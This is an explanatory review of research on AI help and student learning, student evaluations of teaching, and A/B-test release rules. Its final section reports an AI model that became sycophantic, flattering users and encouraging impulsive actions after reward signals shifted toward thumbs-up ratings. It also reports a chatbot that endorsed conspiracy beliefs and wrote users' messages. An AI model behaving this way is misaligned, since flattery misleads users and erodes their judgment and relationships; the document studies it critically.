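Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 61% of those without AI. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with anything from almost no benefit to about half a standard deviation. Only about two-thirds of the students allowed to use AI used it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Students in the bottom quarter by college grades gained almost nothing.

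Contractor and Reyes's March version reports a similar result, a gain of 0.25 on the first test. The findings on essays changed more. The March version reports that graders gave higher marks to essays written with AI, but by July the researchers had found only a small improvement that could be due to chance. They did find that students who had been allowed AI wrote more clearly and relevantly a week later, when nobody had it.

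Students who had been allowed AI also broke the rules more often on the first test. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could explain up to about a third of the gain on that test.

Other trials have found benefits. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a mathematics experiment with 274 people. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for those without help. Contractor and Reyes pooled 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found that AI raised later unaided performance by 0.18 standard deviations on average, though the results ranged from clear losses to large gains.

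That average may be somewhat too favourable, because the 13 experiments don't include those by Liu and colleagues or Shen and Tamkin, which found losses. Many of the 13 also tested specially designed tutors, which may work better than the chatbots most students use. Even so, the evidence doesn't support the claim that AI help generally harms learning.

### Why the results differ

AI may harm learning when it takes over the skill that people need later, and help when it takes over something else. In the Turkish school, the chatbot could solve the kind of problem that was on the exam. At Middlebury, the tests covered facts and concepts, while the AI could do some of the essay writing. Students with AI studied for about as long as those without it, but spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching for information.

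This is much like the test for a desirable difficulty, which is whether overcoming it gives practice at something the later task requires. A chatbot that explains an unfamiliar accounting term leaves a loan officer more time to judge the file, whereas one that recommends refusal does the judging for them. This distinction doesn't explain why students who had used AI also wrote somewhat better essays a week later, despite having practised writing less.

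People's reasons for using the AI probably matter too. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat fee. In the Turkish school, practice counted towards students' grades, so copying could raise their grades immediately. At Middlebury, correct test answers earned tickets in a cash lottery, and students had to stay for at least 50 minutes, so those who saved time with AI had little to do but study. At home they could watch a film instead, so Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

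In one trial, researchers emphasized how students used AI. From the chat records, they classed 49% of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly by having it explain things, and 32% as having it do the work for them. A week later, the first group scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than students without AI, and the second group scored 0.19 higher. Those estimates are too close and too imprecise to show that one way of using AI taught more than the other. Even the students who had the AI do the work showed no loss, so this distinction can't by itself explain why other trials found losses.

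The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant differences in AI's effect by subject, type of learning task, length of study or model version, which gives little support to explanations based on any one of these factors. To find out which features matter, experimenters would have to vary them within one trial, for example by giving everyone the same chatbot but rewarding some people for speed and others for later test scores.

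### Longer periods of use

Most of these trials lasted an hour or two. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale of current AI use, and that usage records cover that scale but don't show what people have learned. School records can fill some of this gap because they often include exams that students take without AI.

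Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished homework 30% faster, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. Scores on entrance exams also fell, and the full loss took about two years to appear. If AI caused these losses, short trials could miss much of the harm. But students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school.

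FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a study in which Rismanchian and colleagues compared students' performance on mathematics word problems and on graphing problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse on word problems in supervised exams but better in unsupervised work. Their exam performance on graphing problems did not decline. A general fall in mathematical ability should have affected both kinds of problem, so the difference suggests that AI use contributed to the decline, although the researchers couldn't see which students had used it.

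### What learners thought of the help

The trials provide much less evidence on whether people like a tool that causes them to lose skill than on whether they lose skill while using it.

| Trial | Unaided performance | What learners reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Worse than without AI | Did not think they had performed worse or learned less |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving tutor | Same as without AI | Thought they had performed better |
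| Liu and colleagues | Worse after using AI | No rating of the AI among the main results |
| Shen and Tamkin | Worse after using AI | Easier task, less learning, high enjoyment in both groups |
| Rotter and colleagues, timed access | Better than with unrestricted AI | Most positive comments; no difference in self-reported awareness of their own thinking |
| Contractor and Reyes | Better after using AI | More enjoyment, same self-rated knowledge |

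The Turkish students came closest to the pattern in Roediger and Karpicke's memory experiments, where the people who learned least were the most confident. Students who used the plain chatbot didn't notice that it had harmed their learning. The hint-giving tutor, designed to protect learning, led to better results, but its users also overestimated their performance rather than thinking less of it. Bastani and colleagues asked students about their preferences after each session, but each class practised with only one of the tools, so we can't tell from their answers which tool students would choose after trying both.

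The programmers judged the effect on their learning more accurately, as those without AI reported learning more and did learn more. Ratings would have favoured the AI for ease but not for learning, so an employer who wanted staff to learn would have had to ask them how much they had learned.

At Middlebury, experience with AI also made students' beliefs about its effect on their scores more accurate. Students who had not been allowed to use AI thought it would have raised their score on the later test by 25 percentage points. Those who had been allowed to use it thought it had raised their score by about 4 points, close to the actual effect of 5. In Kornell and Bjork's painting experiment, by contrast, most people misjudged two methods they had just tried.

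In the reading trial, the students with timed access wrote the most positive comments. Several said that failing first had helped them learn, while some students with unrestricted access complained that it made them lazy or dependent. The comments were optional, and students knew only their own version, but they are evidence against the idea that people always resent having to try first. Rotter and colleagues' questionnaire on awareness of one's own thinking detected no difference between the groups, even though they differed in how accurately they judged their answers.

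The clearest sign that people want AI help even when they are supposed to do without it is that many use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants told not to use AI did so. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% did. These were paid online workers who may have wanted only to finish quickly, so their behaviour doesn't show which design they would choose if they wanted to learn.

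## Student evaluations of teaching and measured learning

Student evaluations of teaching are questionnaires in which students rate a course or teacher, typically in the last few weeks of the course and before they know their final grades. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, date the first evaluations to the 1920s and their spread across the United States to the late 1960s and early 1970s. Nearly all North American colleges now use them, often to help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, much as a bank might use loan officers' ratings to decide which software to keep. Most universities have no comparable measure of how much each teacher's students learned, so they can act on ratings for years without finding out whether the ratings reflect learning.

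### Physics students who learned more and felt they learned less

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared active teaching with lectures on the same material. In the twelfth week of two introductory physics courses at Harvard, they randomly split the students into two groups for two 90-minute classes. One group had active teaching for the first class, on forces in balance, and a lecture for the second, on fluids. The other group had the lecture first. Each instructor stayed with one group and so used both methods.

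Both groups got the same handouts and eventually saw the same solutions. In the lectures, the instructor solved the problems while students filled in the answers. In the active classes, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor explained it. The instructor still spent about half of each active class explaining. At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test written by a researcher who had seen the learning objectives but not the teaching materials.

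The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes, enough to lift an average student above about 68% of those who had the lecture. But they rated the active classes 0.56 standard deviations lower: they felt they had learned less and were less keen to have all their physics classes taught that way.

In this experiment, students performed better overall in the active classes but were less satisfied with them. The judgment-first experiments with AI did not find this combination, even though the active classes resembled judgment-first design. Because every student tried both methods, differences between students can't explain the result. However, only two instructors took part, and students took the tests immediately after class, so the tests didn't measure how much they remembered a month later.

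Deslauriers and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that a smooth lecture makes the material feel easy, as in the experiments with fluent and halting lecturers. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes more disjointed than the lectures, 14 described frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. None complained about working in groups.

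The researchers also found that students who agreed more strongly that the instructor was "effective at teaching" felt they had learned more. Once they took this rating into account, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. They treat the rating as a measure of fluency, partly because students in further interviews said they took the phrase to mean clear, organised and smooth teaching. The link between the rating and the feeling of learning is weaker evidence than the interviews, because two favourable answers on the same form may both reflect a general liking for the class.

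Another proposed cause is that beginners are bad at judging what they have learned. Students who knew more physics beforehand gave ratings that matched their test scores better. A third proposed cause is that students weren't used to so much active work and took the struggle as a sign that they weren't learning. Their usual classes were lectures with occasional group activities, so both methods were a change, but the active one took more effort.

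If inexperience is part of the cause, more advanced students should judge active classes more favourably. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, fits this prediction. Students who already had a degree and a year of medical school felt they had learned more in the active sessions. They also enjoyed them more, thought the instructor more effective and were keener to have other courses taught that way. The subject and the teaching also differed, so the students' experience may not be the reason.

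Other evidence is also mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little group activity. In Allen and Baughman's (2016) *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, some tutorial groups took part in an experiment and analysed their own data, while others analysed data they were given. Students in the active groups showed more knowledge and confidence but did not give better evaluations or report greater satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a difference in either direction.

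### Telling students about the illusion

Deslauriers and colleagues then tried to change students' minds with a 20-minute talk near the start of another physics course that used the same active methods. The instructor presented evidence that active learning works, then used the experiment's results to explain that smooth teaching can make people overestimate what they have learned. In the discussion afterwards, students were most interested in the idea that their feeling of learning could mislead them.

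At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had improved significantly, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it. The researchers report no comparison group, and some students would probably have grown more favourable after a few months of active classes and a good exam result, even without the talk. Students who had heard that researchers wanted them to value active learning may also have given the answer they thought was expected.

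Of the 17 interviewees, 14 said that seeing the experiment's results would affect how they studied. That is more encouraging than the painting experiments, in which most people still believed in grouped study after hearing that mixing usually worked better. But the interviewees may not follow through.

### Many teachers, one exam

Multisection studies are a more direct test of whether students usually give better ratings to teachers who teach them more, which a single experiment can't show. Many universities divide a large course into sections, each with its own teacher, and give every section the same final exam. Researchers calculate the correlation between the sections' average ratings and their average exam scores. If students learn more from highly rated teachers, sections with higher ratings should also have higher scores.

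The design removes differences between subjects and exams, but students often choose their sections. A section of able students may do well in the exam under any teacher and give generous ratings because the course went well for them. The better studies therefore adjust exam scores for students' earlier ability or knowledge.

Cohen (1981) pooled 68 multisection studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between instructor ratings and student achievement, close to the 0.44 that Nielsen and Levy found between performance and preference for software designs. Cohen concluded that students "do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers" by how much they had learned. Defenders of student evaluations cited his analysis for decades.

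Uttl and colleagues argue that the correlation came mostly from small studies. More than a third of the studies Cohen analyzed had ten or fewer sections, and some had only five. A few reported correlations above 0.9, which is implausibly high when so much besides teaching affects exam scores. Cohen weighted every study equally, so one with five sections counted as much as one with 75.

With ten sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, while with 100 sections about 0.20 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to have very high correlations.

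Here is an invented example in which the true correlation is 0.10. Ten small studies have ten sections each, and by chance they find these correlations:

−0.45, −0.25, −0.10, 0.00, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55

Their average is 0.10, as it should be. Two large studies, with 100 sections each, find 0.05 and 0.15. Journals publish both large studies but only the five small ones with the highest correlations. The pooled result then depends on how a reviewer combines them:

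| Studies included | Weighting | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All twelve | Each study counts equally | 0.10 |
| The seven published | Each study counts equally | 0.28 |
| The seven published | Each section counts equally | 0.15 |
| The two large ones | Either | 0.10 |

In this example, a reviewer who gives the published studies equal weight will estimate a correlation nearly three times the true one, even though nobody has falsified anything. Giving large studies more weight removes most of the error. Using only large studies removes all of it here, although in practice there may be too few of them.

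### What remains of the correlation

Uttl and colleagues reanalysed Cohen's data, then ran their own meta-analysis of 97 multisection studies from 51 articles. To correct for the influence of small studies, they estimated how the correlation changed with study size and extrapolated to an infinitely large study. The first column of figures in this table is already weighted towards larger studies.

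| Studies | Average correlation | After correction for small studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's, with a few exclusions | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| All 97 in the new meta-analysis | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that adjusted for earlier ability or knowledge | 0.16 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 0.12 means that ratings explain just over 1% of the variation in average exam scores. The true value of the last figure in the table could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.07. The researchers conclude that students don't learn more from highly rated professors.

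Ratings of particular qualities predicted achievement no better. In 1989, Feldman reported a correlation of 0.57 between achievement and ratings of a teacher's preparation and organisation. After the same correction, Uttl and colleagues estimated it at 0.05.

The reanalysis makes 0.43 hard to defend, but it doesn't establish that the correlation is zero. Even after correction, Cohen's data give 0.27, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. The near-zero result comes from the studies that adjusted for ability. These are better in principle, but the four largest strongly influence the corrected estimate, and three of those four come from a single article on economics courses. Two small studies with strongly negative correlations also lower the average. Without them, the uncorrected average for the studies that adjusted for ability rises from 0.16 to 0.20, although the corrected average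 stays close to zero.

An earlier meta-analysis, Clayson's *Student Evaluations Of Teaching* (2009), had already found a weaker link, with an average correlation of 0.33 when every study counted equally and 0.13 when larger studies counted for more. Uttl and colleagues reject the second figure too, because Clayson entered Cohen's whole meta-analysis as a single study with 35 sections.

### Following students into later courses

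A common exam shows what students know at the end of a course. Two groups of economists studied institutions that assigned students to teachers at random, and looked instead at how those students did in later courses.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students who attended the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Students there can't choose their professors in compulsory courses. They focused on introductory calculus, where every section had the same syllabus and exam. Professors divided the exam marking by question, each marking the same question for every student, so a lenient professor couldn't raise just their own students' scores. All students, including those who had done badly or lost interest, then had to take further courses that built on calculus.

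Having a professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' calculus scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. Professors also differed by about 0.05 standard deviations in their effect on later courses, but the professors with the best calculus results weren't the ones whose students did best later. Professors with better calculus results tended to get higher ratings. This table shows how much a professor's estimated effect changed, in standard deviations among professors, with each extra point of average rating.

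| What students rated | Effect on calculus scores | Effect on later courses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, well-organised instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of questions and problems raised | +0.70 | −0.59 |
| Knowledge of the material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount learned in the course | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Effectiveness in helping students learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

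The professor with the worst estimated effect on later courses came sixth in student evaluations and seventh in calculus results. Professors with more than three years of teaching experience had worse calculus results than less experienced professors but better results in later courses.

The positive and negative figures in the table are nearly equal in size, which may partly come from the statistical model. The model is meant to separate a professor's effect from whatever else made a section unusual, such as a hard-working group of friends. Sections that did well in calculus for such reasons also did well later. The model attributes most of what the calculus and later results have in common to the section, so the professor's estimated effects mainly reflect how those results differ. This can give a professor with a high estimate for one result an artificially low estimate for the other.

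Other figures suggest a smaller conflict. The model's overall estimates imply a correlation of only about −0.15 between professors' effects on calculus and on later courses, which isn't significantly different from zero, while the rankings of individual professors correlate at −0.68. In a 2008 version of the paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West also reached a milder conclusion, calling ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement. That would make ratings uninformative about later learning but not misleading.

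Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, used a different method and found a negative relationship at Bocconi University in Milan. They followed students who started in 1998. The university had randomly assigned these students to a class for each compulsory course. The 2011 version of the paper gives detailed results for 230 classes. Braga and colleagues compared each class's grades in other compulsory courses, taken in the same term or later, with the grades of students who took the same course in another class. They adjusted for class size, the mix of students, lecture times and characteristics of the teachers.

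On average, students of the most effective teacher in a course later scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than students of the least effective one. The researchers estimate that this was worth about 1.4% of a graduate's first salary. Yet a teacher one standard deviation more effective received ratings about half a standard deviation lower for overall teaching quality, which could move a teacher from the middle of the rankings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students got higher grades in the course itself received better ratings.

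Braga and colleagues estimated the effects on current and later grades separately, so the objection to the Air Force Academy's model doesn't apply to them. To check whether students who got a poor grade had worked harder afterwards, they adjusted for earlier grades, and their estimates of teachers' effectiveness changed little. Some students may have unofficially attended a more popular teacher's class, but leaving out the courses where this seemed most common hardly changed the size of the relationship, though the estimate became less certain.

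### How current grades and later performance can conflict

The most likely explanation is that teachers can raise exam scores in ways that don't last. At the Air Force Academy, every professor had a copy of the exam in advance. A professor could drill students on the kinds of problems on it or use the time to teach them why the methods work. Drilling would raise calculus scores, but understanding the methods might help students more in aeronautics a year later. The plain chatbot in the Turkish trial produced a similar gap between practice and exam scores.

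Braga and colleagues set this out in a simple model. A teacher can teach the subject properly or teach to the test. Proper teaching produces knowledge if students make an effort, while teaching to the test gives everyone the same grade with little effort. Students rate a teacher by how satisfied they are:

satisfaction = grade − effort² ÷ (2 × ability)

The second term is the burden of effort, which is lighter for more able students. In an invented example, teaching to the test gives every student a grade of 24 out of 30 for no effort, while proper teaching gives a grade of 20 plus the student's effort. Each student chooses the effort that leaves them most satisfied, which in this example equals their ability, 10 for an able student and 2 for a weaker one.

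| | Grade | Cost of effort | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching to the test, any student | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Proper teaching, able student | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Proper teaching, weaker student | 22 | 1 | 21 |

In a class with four able and 16 weaker students, proper teaching leads to an average grade of 23.6 and average satisfaction of 21.8. Teaching to the test gives 24 for both. A university that relied on grades and ratings would therefore choose the teacher who taught to the test, even though the proper teacher's students had learned more that they could use later.

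Some of the evidence from Bocconi fits the model. In classes with more students who had done well on the entrance test, ratings were closer to teachers' effectiveness. Grades were also more spread out in the classes of effective teachers, as one would expect if those teachers rewarded effort. Students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which supports the assumption that they report how they feel. But the weather result doesn't show that they penalise effort, because bad weather could add noise to ratings of good and bad teachers alike.

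Carrell and West mention other possible mechanisms. An easy introductory course may teach bad study habits or lead students to overestimate their ability. Students may also work harder in later courses because their calculus grade disappointed them. In that case, good teaching would explain little of the first professor's apparent success. The Bocconi data are evidence against this last explanation at that university, but nobody has ruled it out at the Air Force Academy.

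### Lenient marking and unpopular subjects

If students reward easy grades, ratings could correlate positively with exam scores without any extra learning. Braga and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Krautmann and Sander in which teachers who gave higher grades got better ratings even after the researchers accounted for learning. Teachers at Bocconi usually marked their own students' papers, so leniency could have contributed to the link between ratings and current grades, though students filled in the questionnaires before the exam. Leniency can't explain the same link at the Air Force Academy, where professors marked together.

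Ratings are also hard to compare across subjects, because students' interest in a subject before the course is one of the strongest predictors of their ratings. In a survey of 340 undergraduates that Uttl and colleagues describe, fewer than ten were very interested in taking any of the statistics courses, while nearly half were very interested in abnormal psychology. A statistics teacher with below-average ratings may therefore be a good teacher of an unpopular subject. Multisection studies avoid this problem by comparing teachers of the same course, but a department that ranks all its teachers together doesn't. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of chance events such as a rainy day, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage of someone who teaches statistics every year.

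### The case for student ratings

Students know things that an exam can't measure, such as whether a teacher explained things clearly, turned up for appointments, marked fairly and treated them with respect. These matter even if they have no effect on later grades. Bocconi's questionnaire asked about the teacher's availability and the organisation of the course as well as overall quality. A weak correlation with exam scores makes students' ratings a poor substitute for evidence of learning, but it doesn't mean students are wrong about those other things.

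Supporters also value evaluations because they are cheap and give students a say. Uttl and colleagues say the dispute is about using ratings to judge teachers' effectiveness, and accept that letting teachers use them as feedback isn't controversial. Braga and colleagues doubt that most people see satisfying students as the purpose of higher education, though they consider the argument that a university, especially a private one, should aim to do so.

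Teachers whom students like may also help them in ways that the studies of later courses can't detect. Carrell and West cite work by Hoffmann and Oreopoulos (2009), who found that a professor's perceived quality affected whether students dropped a course and whether they took more courses in the subject. Students at the Air Force Academy and Bocconi had to take the later courses, which makes the comparison fairer but hides any benefit from a teacher who persuades students not to give up mathematics.

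Abrami and d'Apollonia point out that standards can be too high as well as too low, and they think ratings help identify teachers who find the right balance. Uttl and colleagues reply that students may prefer a standard too low for their next course or their careers. Teachers would then have to choose between getting good ratings and preparing students properly.

Later performance is also too noisy to judge most individual teachers, so a university that replaced ratings with later grades would often reward professors for luck. At the Air Force Academy, professors taught an average of nearly seven sections each. Over seven sections, chance differences between sections alone would shift a professor's apparent effect on students' performance in later courses by about 0.06 standard deviations, slightly more than the typical real difference between professors.

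The same noise makes the low correlations in multisection studies less damning. In calculus, the variance of professors' effects was 0.0028, the variance from other differences between sections was 0.0255, and the remaining variance among students was about 0.70, or 0.035 for the average of a 20-student section. Even if ratings measured each professor's effect on exam scores perfectly, their correlation with a section's average score would be only:

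√(0.0028 ÷ (0.0028 + 0.0255 + 0.035)) ≈ 0.21

By that standard, a correlation of 0.12 would be more than half of the maximum. The estimate of professors' effects is very imprecise, so the maximum could be much higher or lower, and it would be somewhat higher in larger sections. But multisection studies can't distinguish well between ratings that contain no information about teaching and ratings that contain a fair amount. This argument doesn't account for the negative relationship found in later courses.

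### Whether ratings make teaching worse

Ratings could do more harm once teachers know their careers depend on them. Pellizzari, one of the Bocconi researchers, suggested in a report carried by the radio station WUTC (2014) that evaluations may motivate the opposite of good teaching. None of these studies tested that directly, because none compared universities that base promotions on ratings with universities that don't. Both studies of later courses compared teachers working under the same rules.

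Some evidence suggests that students' reactions affect how teachers teach. According to earlier research that Deslauriers and colleagues cite, a third of instructors who tried active teaching eventually went back to lecturing, and many gave student complaints as the reason. Instructors may find it easier to cite complaints than the extra work of preparing active classes. But if their explanation is accurate, some of them gave up a method that probably taught their students more, because the students couldn't tell that it did.

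## Evidence from deployed products

A software company can act on its users' reactions every week, whereas a university might act on student evaluations once a year. The company usually does this by running an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to the current version of a product (A) or a changed one (B), then compares the groups on a metric such as thumbs-up ratings, return visits or time saved. It also needs a rule for deciding whether to release B, such as releasing it if its users are more satisfied. A large A/B test is very good at showing whether a change affects the metric, but it can't show effects the company doesn't measure.

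### How a release rule can remove useful friction

In this invented example, a company sells the loan officers' decision aid. Officers start with a judgment-first screen, get 80 of 100 decisions right and rate their satisfaction with the tool 4.0 out of 7. Over the next year, the company tests six changes, one after another. The last two columns show how many decisions officers get right after each test under two release rules.

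| Change tested | Satisfaction | Correct decisions per 100 | Running total: only satisfaction counts | Running total: accuracy must not fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearer layout | +0.3 | +2 | 82 | 82 |
| No first answer required | +0.4 | −3 | 79 | 82 |
| Links to evidence in the file | +0.2 | +1 | 80 | 83 |
| No confirmation step for large loans | +0.3 | −2 | 78 | 83 |
| New question about what the AI may have missed | −0.2 | +2 | 78 | 83 |
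| More confident wording of the advice | +0.1 | −1 | 77 | 83 |

If the company judges changes only by satisfaction, it releases all of them except the new question. Satisfaction rises with every release and ends at 5.3, while accuracy falls from 80 to 77. Nobody at the company decided to make the tool less safe, and some of the releases did help.

The second rule requires satisfaction to rise and accuracy not to fall. Under this rule, the company keeps the first answer and the confirmation step, and officers end up with 83 correct decisions and a satisfaction score of 4.5. But the company also has to leave out the new question, because officers dislike it. To add it, the company has to decide how many correct decisions a point of satisfaction is worth. If a point is worth five correct decisions per 100, the company should add the question, and accuracy reaches 85. If a point is worth eight,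 the company should add the question but drop the first answer and the confirmation step.

Accuracy is also much harder to measure than satisfaction. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the company needs about 140 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.4-point gain from dropping the first answer. For the same chance of detecting the fall in accuracy from 82% to 79%, it needs about 2,700 decisions with each version, and must know which were right. With 500 decisions each, the test would miss the fall nearly four times in five. A company that releases any change unless a test shows a statistically significant loss of accuracy could therefore still drop the first answer.

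The example assumes that the first answer both helps officers and annoys them. Experiments with AI advice have rarely found both effects together, and removing a step that doesn't improve decisions does no harm.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of a release rule failing is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

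User feedback contributed to the problem in two ways, first in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring them on several "reward signals", and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

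An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins 7.7 to 6.3. If its weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8, even though the main signal still counts for more.

User feedback also affected the decision to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI tried several versions of the update on some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too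 eager to validate people. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released HH based on the users' reactions.

So far this looks like the satisfaction-only column of the table, except that some staff had noticed the problem. But within two days, so many users had complained about absurd flattery that OpenAI decided to withdraw the update. The people who complained may have had different tastes from the people in the A/B test, or flattery that is pleasant in one answer may become grating after many. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

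Complaints were an unreliable safeguard, though. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which users had complained about much less. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version.

OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also planned to let more users test models and comment on them before release. More feedback of the same kind might not have helped, since the users who tried HH had liked it.

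### How people rate flattery and harmful advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments that help explain why a flattering model would do well in an A/B test. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person in their role to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either supported or criticised their actions. The table shows the estimated effect of getting support instead of criticism, on 7-point scales.

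| | First imagined disputes | Second imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. In a second experiment, they rated replies lower when told that an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much.

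The results for real conflicts are harder to interpret. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some users were presumably in the right and had good reason to dislike a chatbot that condemned them. None of the experiments included a neutral reply. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a fair comparison may be difficult to design. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people rate bad advice highly, if the Reddit forum's verdicts can be trusted.

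Anthropic's records of real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In some of these, Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, supported a user's belief in a conspiracy or wrote every message the user sent to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

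The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A few conversations showed signs that harm had already happened, and their ratings seem to have depended on whether the user had noticed. Conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings, since people who didn't know their beliefs were false had no reason to give a low rating. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their values, often because they regretted a message that Claude had written for them.

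These ratings don't show that users preferred the harmful advice to something better, because nobody saw an alternative. Someone who asked the AI to write a message may simply be pleased that it did. The ratings also came only from people who chose to give them.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether training would reinforce the pattern. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores to train a chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best. The selected responses were about as likely to be disempowering as responses picked at random, so high ratings for harmful conversations don't automatically make a model more harmful. However, Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest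 and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a company used thumbs-up ratings alone.

### Whether metrics have removed an effective safeguard

There is now fairly strong evidence that users reward agreeable answers. It is much harder to find evidence that a company removed a step that was helping people think in order to improve its metrics. Someone would have to show that the step worked in the actual product and that users made worse decisions after it was removed. Companies rarely measure either, and they have little reason to publish the results if they do.

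The GPT-4o update comes closest to a deployed example, because user feedback weakened a scoring rule in training that had been limiting flattery. Unlike a decision aid, the rule was never visible to users and didn't require them to do anything.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional beliefs. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

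OpenAI let users choose a friendlier personality, but it also kept adding protections, such as alerts to parents when a child mentions plans for self-harm. So making the product safer did create commercial pressure to make it more appealing. The investigation doesn't show whether the changes made it less safe.

### Study tools that students can leave

A company can also keep a safeguard but let each user switch it off. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks students questions and gives hints instead of answers. If a student asks for the answer outright, ChatGPT explains that working the problem out is better for learning. But students can turn the mode off at any point in a conversation (Axios, *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers*, 2025) and get the answer anyway. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to require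 study mode, though it might add one later.

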